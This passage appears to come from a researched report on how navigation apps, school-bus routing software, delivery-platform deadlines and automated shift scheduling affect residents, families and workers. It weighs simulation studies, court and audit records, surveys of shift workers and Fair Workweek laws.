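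In Chan and colleagues' simulation of the Bay Area, traffic moved in the opposite direction when all drivers could reroute. It shifted from roads that carry large volumes at higher speeds (classes 2 and 3 on a map company's five-class scale, where class 1 is the fastest highways) to moderate-speed roads between neighbourhoods (class 4) and local streets (class 5). About 7,000 kilometres of local streets gained traffic, though on three quarters of that length the gain was fewer than six vehicles over the whole morning peak. Of the streets that gained traffic, 440 kilometres were congested, carrying more than 75% of their capacity, and 110 of those kilometres had not been congested before. San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont had the largest increases, with an average of 70 extra vehicles on their local roads.

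This is much closer to what residents of cut-through streets report. One possible explanation for the Italian result is that Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so that the services would rely on typical traffic. They did this to exclude accidents, strikes and roadworks, which their simulation couldn't reproduce. Apps are probably most likely to send cars off the highway during such disruptions, so the study may have missed much of the diversion that residents notice. This is an inference that the study did not test.

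ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* describes the simulation that comes closest to testing whether accidents cause apps to divert traffic. Bayen's institute at Berkeley modelled two hours of traffic around a freeway accident, once with no app users and once with 20%. In the run with app users, many drivers left the freeway. The accident cleared after 45 minutes, but the apps didn't detect this immediately and kept diverting cars, which backed up side roads and blocked ramps miles away. The result supports the idea that accidents cause diversion, but it doesn't show that diversion is absent on ordinary days, because both runs included the accident.

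Accidents can't fully explain why traffic moves onto local roads, because Chan and colleagues simulated a normal day and still found it happening. According to KSL's *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving*, the diverted traffic that troubled Fremont came with the regular morning and evening commutes. Live information alone may be enough to divert traffic. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* includes a fifteen-minute simulation of two alternative roads, in which more of the traffic took the fast road with little capacity as more drivers received live information.

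The baselines probably matter at least as much. In the Italian simulations, the program randomly distorts the travel times that drivers without an app use to choose routes, so some of them end up on minor streets that no sensible route would include. Giving them all good directions is almost certain to put them back on the main roads and reduce the number of streets in use. Cornacchia and colleagues found similar results with less distortion and with more, but every version contained some. In the Bay Area simulation, drivers without live navigation take the routes that would be fastest on empty roads, however bad the traffic, so an app can do little except move them off those routes.

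Real drivers are presumably somewhere in between. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) cites recent studies in which traffic typically concentrates on a few corridors and drivers often overlook faster alternatives, which seems closer to the Bay Area baseline. The recorded routes in Google's study would be a better baseline than either, but the study doesn't break down its results by type of road. To settle the matter, somebody would have to simulate one city with one set of habits for drivers without apps, and compare typical routes, live routes and an accident, which none of these studies did. Both patterns could also occur in the same city, with most traffic shifting to the main roads while a few streets beside a crowded ramp fill up.

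### Real apps and real drivers

The companies keep their routing algorithms secret, so each team had to use a substitute. Cornacchia and colleagues came closest to the real algorithms by using routes from the services themselves, but they had to leave out Waze, Apple Maps and Google's eco-routing, which offered no public interface for such requests. Routes from the services they could include overlapped by 76% on average, so competition between these services may do little to spread traffic out. Google's researchers ranked a set of plausible Google Maps routes by simulated travel time, without the route changes the real app suggests during a trip. Chan and colleagues wrote their own routing rule.

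Simulated drivers are also more obedient than real ones. In the Bay Area simulation, every driver accepts a new route as soon as the software offers it. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021) summarizes a survey of 237 people, in which a quarter of app users said they always follow the suggested route and another 46% said they do so on 80 to 99% of trips. Drivers wanted to save three to five minutes before they would change route. This minimum saving affects the results, because Chan and colleagues found that total delay rose when they required a larger saving before rerouting a car, and that this setting mattered more than how often drivers checked for alternatives.

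Surveys may also overstate how many drivers would leave a freeway during an incident. STRIDE's *Final Technology Transfer Report* (2021), from a transport research centre based at the same university, used survey answers to estimate that up to 40% would, but observations on the road suggested far fewer. Traffic signals at the off-ramps limited how many cars could leave. The Bay Area simulation had no detailed signal timings and accounted for signals only by lowering road capacities, so it may let too many cars leave the freeway.

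Chan and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with real traffic from 2019. The run in which 60% of trips could reroute matched best, and several surveys have found that close to that share of American smartphone owners use navigation daily. The match is encouraging, but most of the traffic counts came from highways and bridges, so it is little evidence of accuracy on a particular back street. Researchers can observe real drivers following real directions only in a field experiment, such as the one Google ran in ten cities.

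### The people along the route

All three studies measure driving time, fuel, emissions or the number of cars. None measures harm to residents, so from the residents' point of view the studies' own measures suffer from scope misspecification. The figure of 110 kilometres of newly congested streets in the Bay Area is based on road capacity, and a quiet street can become much noisier, and more dangerous for a child on a bicycle, long before traffic reaches 75% of its capacity. In the Italian simulations, carbon dioxide rose and fell almost exactly with noise and nitrogen oxides on each road. It is therefore a fair guide to what the cars emit, but a poor guide to what people hear or breathe, because that depends on how many people live there and how close they are to the road.

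If apps move traffic from side streets onto arterials, as in Italy, Cornacchia and colleagues expect neighbourhoods beside those arterials to have more pollution and noise, and perhaps lower property values.

In *Who Breathes the Detour?*, Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas (2026) simulated air pollution at people's homes in six Swiss villages near the Gotthard road tunnel, where navigation systems send drivers onto the valley road when the motorway backs up. Their program tracks each vehicle, estimates its exhaust, models how the pollutants spread and calculates a pollution score for every resident. On a busy Saturday in July, the extra pollution per person was highest in Wassen, where a motorway exit leads into the village. It was low in Erstfeld and Göschenen, where most homes stand away from the road. In Schattdorf, the largest village, it was about the same on a quiet Wednesday in November as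 on the July Saturday, because residents' own weekday trips had replaced the detour traffic.

Zeiter and colleagues also simulated some of the cars in Schattdorf switching to parallel streets, and nitrogen dioxide at people's homes went down. The result comes from a single run, and they chose the share of rerouted cars because the resulting maps looked plausible. Their main model leaves out wind and hills, a serious simplification for an Alpine valley, and they had no independent measurements to check it against. They compared a busy day with a quiet one, rather than days with and without navigation apps, so the apps' share of Wassen's pollution remains unknown.

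## Case reports: residential streets, school buses and food delivery

Journalists, judges and auditors have recorded what happened in particular places after routing or dispatch software changed how people traveled. Their accounts include problems that the simulations leave out, such as blocked driveways and children who got home hours late. But the accounts seldom include measurements from before the software was in use, so the cause is often disputed.

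### Cut-through streets

Sherman Oaks is a hilly part of Los Angeles beside the 405 freeway. In the mid-2010s, reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* found more than two dozen cars queuing at a red light there at 7:30 on a Monday morning. The queue stretched across the driveways of more than a dozen houses, and over 150 cars passed in less than an hour. Janna Wong Healy, a resident, said drivers used to try Sepulveda Boulevard when the freeway was jammed, and another main road when Sepulveda was jammed too. "Now, they come straight to us," she said. In Boyle Heights, on the other side of the city, a woman noticed lines of expensive cars crawling past a public housing project and worried about traffic near an elementary school.

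Nobody had counted cars on these streets before, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 150. The city's transportation department received hundreds of complaints a year but couldn't tell how many involved Waze. Its spokeswoman pointed out that the population and the economy had grown and that traffic was worse everywhere. Waze, which had about two million users in the area, replied that it sends them on various routes to avoid causing congestion, and that it had seen no data suggesting unusually heavy use of any one residential street. The company was in the best position to know, since its app records where users drive, but it gave the newspaper no figures for particular streets.

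The NZ Herald describes similar disputes elsewhere. Bates Mattison, a councilman in Brookhaven, Georgia, said that some residential streets had gained 45,000 cars a day. A large main road carries about that many, so the figure is presumably a total for several streets. Mattison blamed population growth, not the apps, for the traffic itself. He said that growth had overwhelmed the main intersections and that the apps showed drivers ways around them that they wouldn't otherwise have known.

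A case in Maryland separates the two causes better because the traffic arrived suddenly. During nearby roadworks, a resident named Connor counted a vehicle every two seconds one afternoon on a street with a single usable lane. That rate, 1,800 an hour, is close to the capacity of a freeway lane. He checked Waze and confirmed that it was sending drivers down his street. When the roadworks ended, traffic fell but was still three or four times what it had been before. General growth can't plausibly explain such a large increase in so short a time. However, the comparison is one resident's estimate, and some drivers may have found the shortcut by following other cars. Paul Silberman, a traffic engineer, told the newspaper that such shortcuts had always spread by word of mouth and now spread much faster.

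Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, said the app would keep using any legal street because "the traffic has to go somewhere." The company was also working on alerts for school zones. In Portland, Oregon, drivers avoiding construction had filled a street meant mainly for bicycles, and the city put barrels across parts of it. The barrels changed a constraint on the apps' routing without changing their objective, and the apps soon stopped recommending the route.

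### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, tried to close roads throughout the town to out-of-towners. The town is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York, and WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that drivers had used it as a detour for decades. Police chief Tom Rowe blamed navigation apps for a recent influx of thousands of cars a day, which his 18 officers couldn't manage. Mayor Judah Zeigler told CBS News that the apps were directing 8,000 extra vehicles onto side streets.

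In January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets at rush hour to drivers who didn't live in the borough or have a destination there. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail, according to Bariso's opinion in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018). Rowe told the Butler Eagle that Waze had been "extremely helpful" and had added the closures to its map, but he thought the apps should do more to check whether a road was suitable for through traffic.

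The closures seem to have worked. Brazeal (2018), in *Roads for Residents Only*, summarizes a magazine report that traffic on the streets became calmer. Yet the borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey, in *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*, that Leonia had never enforced the ban. If both accounts are right, the signs and the altered maps caused most of the change. The closures also harmed some of the people they were meant to protect. Shopkeepers complained of losing customers, parents driving children to school said they were stopped, and residents found it awkward to have out-of-town visitors.

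Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home through Leonia every day, sued the borough, and the state's transportation department joined the case. In August 2018 Judge Bariso declared the closures void because they affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and the department had not approved them. He ordered Leonia to take down the signs and tell Waze and the other apps that the streets were open, according to CBS News. He did not rule on whether a town may reserve its streets for its residents.

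Leonia passed new ordinances within weeks. The Press Group's *Street fight moves back to court room* reports that one covered 40 roads and another covered 20 near Grand Avenue, and that neighbouring Englewood objected on behalf of its residents. The state's transportation commissioner rejected the ordinances without reviewing the traffic evidence, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion. In *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), an appeals court told the commissioner to conduct the review the law required.

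She did so and rejected them again, and the court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). She rejected them partly because she concluded from the state's traffic counts that Leonia's rush-hour problems did not come from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through to the bridge. She also thought the closures would create new hazards, and noted that Leonia still relied on a 1998 report and had not supplied its engineer's certification.

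That finding contradicts the mayor's figure of 8,000 vehicles. Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported the closures, but the opinion prints neither side's figures. The judges didn't decide whose counts were better, because they only had to check that the commissioner's decision was reasonable and supported by evidence. The 1998 report predates phone navigation apps, so it can show that Leonia had a traffic problem before the apps but not how much they added. Leonia's public record is the fullest of any of these street disputes, but it doesn't show what share of the traffic came from the apps.

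### Boston's start times

School bus planning is better documented, because school districts have to publish their plans. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a contest for better bus-planning software, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won it. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's program, which assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and then assigns buses to the routes. The district used the program in the summer of 2017 and needed 7% fewer buses.

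The district also asked the team to redesign school start times. A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they open at different hours, so changing the hours can save more buses than improving the routes alone. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes the plan. It was meant to save money, let teenagers sleep later, get young children home before dark and share convenient start times more fairly between racial groups. The most popular starts were between 8 and 9 a.m. White students were the only group more likely to start then than at any other time, though only 39% of them did. Under the plan, about 54% of the students in each major group would start then.

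Boston's school district could give teenagers later starts without running more buses only by starting elementary schools earlier, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). The plan would have changed the hours of 84% of schools and moved some young children from a 9:30 start to 7:15.

The district published the schedule in December 2017, and more than 8,000 people signed a petition against it. Parents objected that young children would lose sleep and that earlier dismissals would require them to pay for more after-school care. Families with children in different schools faced up to three bus schedules. Some parents of teenagers complained that school would now end too late for jobs and activities. About 80 people testified against the plan. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier neighbourhoods, but the NAACP, a civil rights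 organization, also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households are less able to rearrange their days.

Figures that superintendent Tommy Chang gave to defend the plan may help explain why. According to GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. The plan would make early starts equally common by raising the share to just under half in every group, including the two that already had the most early starts. This is an improvement under a measure of fairness that compares groups with each other, but parents who compare the new schedule with the old one may not see it that way.

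The district withdrew the new hours before Christmas. In a letter to families, printed in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, Chang wrote that the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended." Boston kept the new bus routing, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved $3 million to $5 million a year. It gave up as much as $15 million in further savings from the new start times.

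Whether the objective was misspecified depends on whom one asks. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, listed what the program was optimizing: teenagers' sleep, getting young children home before dark, support for children with special needs, cost and fairness. He thought people who understood these aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall. His list does not include keeping a family's existing arrangements or giving siblings compatible hours. From many parents' point of view, then, the objective was too narrow. Goodman suggests the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, but points out that this would have meant less equity, because the existing schedule was unequal.

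The district had reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach, but people had discussed the aims without seeing how the plan would change their own mornings. The district also knew from a survey that parents within every school wanted opposite things, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), so no schedule could have pleased them all. No child ever went to school on the new timetable, so the harm in this case is the harm families expected.

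### Louisville's first day of school

Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers, and in 2021 it hired AlphaRoute to design start times and routes that would need fewer drivers. The new system began on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. Some children got home hours late, and the district cancelled the next four days of school (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS cancels another two days of school after bus fiasco*, 2023). District officials at first said the learning curve had been too steep (Schreiner, Lovan and Loller, *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change*, 2023).

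The district then paid a consulting firm to find out what had gone wrong. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* draws on 101 interviews, emails, visits to 32 schools and the buses' GPS records. Of the morning arrivals that GPS recorded, 68% came after the bell. The figure was 45% at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40. Lateness would rise this way if buses that fell behind on the first run started the second one late. Some of the recorded late arrivals may be errors, because the district hadn't set up the GPS zones around its schools properly.

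Prismatic Services traced part of the delay to numbers people had typed into a spreadsheet. AlphaRoute had asked the district how many seconds to allow for each stop and for each child getting on or off. The district answered "60?" and "10?", question marks included, but AlphaRoute's later notes on the same spreadsheet list 30 and 5. The district also wanted buses to arrive 15 to 20 minutes before the morning bell, while AlphaRoute's notes list 5 minutes.

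On a hypothetical run with ten stops and fifty children, boarding takes a little over 18 minutes at 60 seconds per stop and 10 seconds per child, and about 9 minutes at half those times. If the longer times are right, a bus scheduled using the shorter ones falls about 9 minutes behind on each run and is more than 27 minutes behind after three. Drivers had previously made two runs in a morning, but by January 2024 most buses had to make at least three.

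Optimization makes such errors worse. Idle time in a schedule, even unplanned, can absorb a slow stop, but a program that minimizes the number of buses will use up every spare minute its inputs seem to allow. The district also wanted less crowded buses and shorter rides, but AlphaRoute's summary of its aims began with reducing the number of buses and mentioned neither. AlphaRoute's plan used 567 buses, compared with the 770 routes the district had run two years earlier. The buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, although Prismatic Services acknowledges that some of the increase may have had other causes. The plan also mostly sacrificed another of the district's goals, later hours for teenagers, and ten high schools and twelve middle schools kept their 7:40 start.

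According to the audit, the routes also left out nearly all the students at two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. Some children had to cross large roads without a crosswalk to reach their bus. The district had given AlphaRoute a list of everyone entitled to ride instead of an estimate of who would. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, where about as many students are eligible as in Louisville, used real passenger numbers when it changed its start times. It has three start times and 519 buses, while Louisville had nine start times and up to 564 buses.

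People who could have caught the mistakes saw the routes too late. The district normally finished its routes by 1 July, but AlphaRoute delivered the final ones around 17 July. Managers had largely kept the transportation department out of the planning, partly because they doubted its staff would be objective. Once the department's coordinators had the routes, they worked 35 straight days trying to fix them. School principals quickly noticed that many runs were too long. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to run 20 to 30 minutes late.

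AlphaRoute blames changes the district made after receiving the plan. In a press release, the company said that somebody had added 5,000 stops to its final plan without updating the travel times or the later trips of the same buses. Prismatic Services accepts that the number of stops rose from 33,363 to 38,389, but argues that at least some of the new stops repaired omissions in AlphaRoute's plan. Its estimates for six kinds of repair add up to 5,018 stops, which would account for nearly all of the increase. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could give the auditors a breakdown of the reasons for the added stops, so the estimates are hard to check. Both explanations may be partly true, since a necessary stop still delays a bus if nobody updates its timetable.

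Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) describes a 16-page reply that the company also sent to the school board. In it, AlphaRoute denies overlooking the two schools and says that it delivered a finished plan in May, but that the district then asked for an entirely new one with new data in June. Tatia Prieto, the lead auditor, answered that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so that staff could look at where the stops were. But her report mentions that the district sent AlphaRoute stop changes for about 17,000 students in June or July, which gives the company's complaint some support.

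In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024), AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, accused the auditors of a conflict of interest because Prismatic also advises districts on bus routes. Prieto denies that the two firms compete. Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports that the district agreed with nearly all of the audit's recommendations but disagreed with how the auditors presented them. The district later stopped providing buses to magnet schools, which are specialized schools that draw students from across the district.

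The district, the company and the parents in Louisville all agreed that children should get to school on time, and the plan failed by that standard. Better numbers or a trial run could have exposed the problem. In Boston, the MIT program calculated correctly, as far as anyone knows, but people disagreed about how to weigh one family's morning against another's. Better numbers would not have settled that argument. A district that treats a dispute like Boston's as a technical fault will keep refining a plan that people reject. If it mistakes a fault like Louisville's for resistance to change, it may dismiss the bus coordinator who knows how long it takes fifty children to board.

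### Delivery deadlines in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of the country's two largest food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, which had about three million registered riders each. The reporters spoke to about thirty riders, as well as station managers, police officers and researchers. Chuang (2020) translated the report into English.

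It mainly describes how delivery deadlines shrank. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019. Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. For full-time riders, too many late orders could reduce the whole station's income. One rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved five minutes per delivery. Another rider thought that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day.

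When riders hurry, they may shorten the deadlines for later deliveries. The platform sets a deadline by estimating how long a delivery will take, and its best evidence is how long earlier ones took. Riders afraid of a penalty speed and run red lights. The platform records their trips as quick deliveries but doesn't record how the riders managed it, so the next estimate is shorter and the next rider has to hurry more. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm" that riders use to cope with the platform's algorithm.

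Suppose a platform sets each month's deadline three minutes above the previous month's average delivery time, and riders aim to arrive five minutes early to be safe. With a 40-minute deadline they take 35 minutes, so the next deadline is 38. They then take 33, and the following deadline is 36. The deadline falls by two minutes a month even though the roads, scooters and routes have not changed. It stops falling only when the riders can't go any faster or the company sets a minimum. A warehouse rate based on colleagues' pace can rise in the same way.

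Interviews can't show how much of the decline came from this loop. Managers also chose to speed up deliveries, and Meituan sent the station manager three notices ordering this between 2016 and 2019. Some of the time may also have been saved harmlessly. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better planning let four riders do work that had needed five. Separating these causes would require the platforms' records of how they set each deadline.

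Other problems in the report have simpler explanations. Riders complained that Meituan's app directed them to ride against traffic. Caodao, a video blogger who worked as a rider for less than a week, found that the app was giving her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculating her delivery time from them. This input was unrealistic, like the boarding times in Louisville. People also made the software's plans harsher. Meituan's system stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12, but station managers could override the limit by hand in bad weather, and one rider reported carrying 16 orders at once.

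The platforms had tried to make the work safer before the report came out. Meituan's delivery team said its estimates allowed for slow lifts and that it had developed a voice-controlled headset, but none of the riders the reporters interviewed had received one. The company also showed safety videos on riders' phones at random moments and blocked new orders until the video ended, but it left delivery deadlines unchanged. One rider pulled over to watch a video during the busiest part of the day, and a speeding bicycle hit him.

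The evidence of physical harm is serious but hard to connect with the deadlines. Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* cites Shanghai police figures of one death or injury involving delivery workers every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. The Next Web reports that police in Chengdu recorded 196 accidents and 155 deaths or injuries in the first seven months of 2018. Neither figure accounts for the number of deliveries, and the industry was growing so fast that accidents could have multiplied even if each trip had become no more dangerous. Sun Ping, who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, considers the shrinking deadlines the most important cause. Her judgment and the riders' accounts are better evidence for the link than the police totals are.

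Both platforms responded within about a day, with what Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) called a small reprieve. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many people criticized for passing the problem to the customer. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me also promised not to punish riders with good records for late deliveries. Meituan gave riders an eight-minute buffer and said it would extend deadlines or stop taking orders in bad weather. Riders pointed out that the faulty directions remained. Meituan's ability to add the buffer so quickly shows that the earlier deadlines had been a choice.

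The government acted more slowly. In guidelines issued in July 2021, the market regulator and other agencies told platforms to relax delivery deadlines and not to hold riders to the "strictest algorithm." Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, argue that the riders' case influenced the broader rules on algorithms that China issued the same year. Those rules also cover how platforms assign orders and set working hours. Caixin Global's *China drafts rules to curb food delivery platforms fee hikes* (2025) describes draft rules from September 2025 that include fatigue alerts and a cap on daily hours. Long hours are a separate danger from short deadlines. A rider in Hangzhou collapsed and died in September 2024 after working 18-hour days.

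A national standard followed in December 2025. Under the standard, platforms should take account of road conditions, weather, the number of orders a rider is carrying and whether a building has a lift, according to Cheng (2025), *New rules for food delivery sector*. Riders had complained to *Renwu* about much the same things five years earlier. The standard is a recommendation, but Meituan, JD and Taobao promised to adopt it. The Star's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the central authorities issued a broader policy on contracts, pay and protection for platform workers, meant to standardize employment practices by 2027. MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026) reports that in August, after talks in Beijing with couriers, academics and lawmakers, the three companies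 agreed to further measures to ease the pressure their algorithms put on riders.

A deadline that allows for rain and stairs corrects the estimate of delivery time, and a cap on hours adds a constraint, but neither necessarily stops dangerous riding from shortening future deadlines. If riders still earn more by running red lights, their times will still be recorded as normal. The new rules should be judged by whether accidents per delivery go down, which outsiders can check only if platforms publish the numbers of accidents and deliveries.

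### How common are such cases?

A single well-documented case can establish that something happens. For example, drivers followed Waze down a street in Maryland, and AlphaRoute's notes halved the boarding times. Case reports can also show the steps that led to an outcome, which a statistical comparison of accident rates or travel times can miss. Without the audit, for instance, Louisville might look like a district whose families disliked change.

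Case reports are a poor guide to how often the harm occurs, because people write about the places where something went wrong. Reporters visited Sherman Oaks because its residents had complained, and had no reason to visit streets that lost traffic when drivers found a better route. Many school districts use routing software, but those whose buses arrive on time rarely commission audits. *Renwu* spoke to about thirty of nearly six million riders. Measuring how common unstable hours or dangerous deadlines are requires a sample of workers chosen without regard to whether they have complained.

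## Surveys of shift workers and evaluations of scheduling laws

The Shift Project runs the largest American survey of hourly workers' schedules. The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett founded it about ten years ago, after working parents told them in interviews how hard it was to arrange childcare around changing hours or live on an income that rose and fell every week. Large surveys did not measure these problems well.

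No public list of shop and restaurant workers exists, so the project finds them through advertising. Meta lets advertisers target people it has identified as employees of a particular company (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026, *Fair Workweek laws in the US*). The project buys Facebook and Instagram adverts aimed at the staff of large chains such as Walmart, and the adverts link to an online questionnaire. Meta identifies about 41% of the workers at these companies, and roughly 1.1% of the people who see an advert answer the survey.

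The Shift Project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026) reports figures for 2023 to 2025 from workers in food service, retail, logistics and hospitality. Fifty-nine percent usually got their schedule less than two weeks ahead. In the previous month, 63% had seen the timing of a shift change, 26% had worked an on-call shift and 15% had had a shift cancelled. Forty-two percent had worked a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning. Nearly nine in ten had experienced at least one of these five conditions.

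These workers did not come to the researchers' attention by complaining, as the residents and riders in case reports did. But they chose whether to answer, and only about 1% responded, which could skew the results. Workers angry about a cancelled shift may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, or may have less time for it. Schneider and colleagues found that their respondents' wages and schedules closely match those in government surveys with much higher response rates, so any distortion is probably modest. The figures describe large chains and can't be extended to family restaurants.

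*Unpredictable and Unstable* (Bruey, Soto and colleagues, 2026) covers fast-food workers in Los Angeles County, whom the project surveyed from 2021 to 2025. The average worker's busiest week in a month had 13 more hours of work than the slowest. About two thirds wanted more hours than they usually got, and eight in ten wanted a steadier schedule.

### Sleep, distress and money

The project's founding study is *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (2018), which the American Sociological Review later published. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Unstable Work Schedules Affect Employees’ Physical and Mental Health*, it used answers from 28,000 retail and food workers. Those with less stable schedules reported more psychological distress, poorer sleep and less happiness. Low wages were also associated with these problems, but much more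 weakly. Bruey and colleagues cite a similar comparison from *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, where unstable schedules were more strongly associated with poor sleep than night shifts or having a young child were.

Schneider and Harknett also found that money trouble at home accounted for some of the association between schedules and wellbeing, but conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for much more. If they are right, paying a worker for a cancelled shift compensates for only the smaller part of the harm. Many people seem to value stability for its own sake. In a Federal Reserve survey that Schneider and Harknett cite, 40% of workers preferred a stable job to a variable one that paid "a lot more."

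These findings don't prove that unstable schedules cause poor health. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) point out in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* that unpredictable hours often come with low wages and other bad conditions. A shop that cancels shifts may also have a bullying manager, and researchers can adjust only for what they asked about. Poor health might also lead to unstable schedules, if people in poor health have less choice of jobs. And because the same person reports both the schedule and the mood, a miserable month may make both answers more negative. *Unstable hours, unequal health* avoids the recruitment problem by using linked records from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey, and it too found that unstable hours may be a health risk. But workers were not randomly assigned to their hours in either that study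 or the Shift Project.

The surveys also don't show what part software plays. Workers report what happened to their shifts, but few could know whether a program or a manager made the change. Employers' records are more informative, though incomplete. The business researchers Caleb Kwon and Ananth Raman obtained scheduling data from seven retail chains for *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*. All seven used the same AI scheduling tool, which typically drafted each week's schedule three to four weeks ahead, according to an appendix. Yet before Los Angeles passed its scheduling law, half the shifts there had less than 14 days' notice, counted from the last edit. In these chains, then, the short notice came from managers' edits to the software's drafts. The records don't show why managers made these edits. Some were probably reacting to new sales figures, a worker's request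 for the day off, or an unworkable draft.

### LanguageLine

In *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, Huo (2026) reports for NPR on a case in which workers could name the software. LanguageLine Solutions provides interpreters by phone and video to hospitals, courts and public agencies. In 2025 it began using a program from the company NiCE to forecast calls and set schedules. That year, interpreters started finding unpaid blocks of "mandatory involuntary time off" in their working weeks.

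Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter for LanguageLine in Brooklyn, had worked regular full-time hours. Later, she would finish a shift on Thursday and learn that she had no work on Friday. Sometimes she came back from lunch to find that her day was over. Tax forms show that her income from LanguageLine fell by 18% between 2024 and 2025, and one part-time colleague lost more than 70%. Karolina Yermak, a Russian interpreter, described a day with seven hours off and then an hour and a half of work in the evening. The company's code of conduct barred interpreters from filling the gaps with work for other translation services.

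LanguageLine says it received fewer calls than expected and blames industry-wide conditions, including the current US administration's new policies. It acknowledges that schedules have been "more unpredictable than normal" and says it is adjusting the system to make them steadier.

Demand fell in the same year that the new software was introduced, and a manager scheduling by hand would also have cut hours, so the loss of pay doesn't show which was responsible. The changes in schedules are better evidence of the software's effect. Workers said that LanguageLine had reduced their hours before, but that their schedules had not been so fragmented. They also used to have a minute or two between calls, and now had only a compulsory 15 seconds. If demand had fallen and nothing else had changed, interpreters would have waited longer for each call. The shorter gaps suggest that the company was matching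 staff to calls much more tightly, which is what such software is for. Confirming this would require LanguageLine's records of staffing at similar call volumes before and after the switch.

Schneider told Huo that a before-and-after case like this is unusually valuable because few case studies have documented scheduling tools reducing pay. He described the change as a "risk shift" from the company to its workers. New York City law prohibits much of what Valerus described, but it applies to fast food and retail, not interpreters.

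### What Fair Workweek laws require

San Francisco's scheduling law took effect in 2015, and the Shift Project counts nine later ones, in eight cities and the state of Oregon. Most of these laws, which supporters call Fair Workweek laws, apply to large chains in retail and food service, and nearly all require 14 days' notice of the schedule. An employer can still change a shift after that but owes the worker extra pay, known as predictability pay. Workers may refuse a clopening, usually defined as a shift that starts within ten or eleven hours of the end of the last one, and earn extra if they accept it. Many of the laws also require employers to offer spare hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

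| Place | Changing a shift's time | Cancelling or shortening a shift | Clopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, Oregon, Los Angeles | One hour's pay | Half the lost pay | 1.5 times normal pay |
| Philadelphia | One hour's pay | Half the lost pay | $40 |
| Chicago | One hour's pay | One hour's pay, or half the lost pay with under 24 hours' notice | 1.25 times normal pay |
| New York City (fast food) | $10–15 | $20–75 | $100 |

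For an employer that minimizes labour cost, most of these rules are prices. In Los Angeles, cancelling a six-hour shift at short notice costs the employer $54 if the worker earns $18 an hour, while moving the shift costs $18. The $18 is the same whether the shift moves by an hour or to another day, so an employer that has decided to pay it has no reason under the law to keep the change small. A fixed price can match the harm only on average, as in the invented example of the $96 shift.

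Other rules act as constraints. A worker with the right to refuse a clopening can block that shift no matter how much the employer would pay, but only if the worker dares to refuse. New York also forbids fast-food employers from cutting anyone's hours by more than 15% without just cause, however much money the cut would save.

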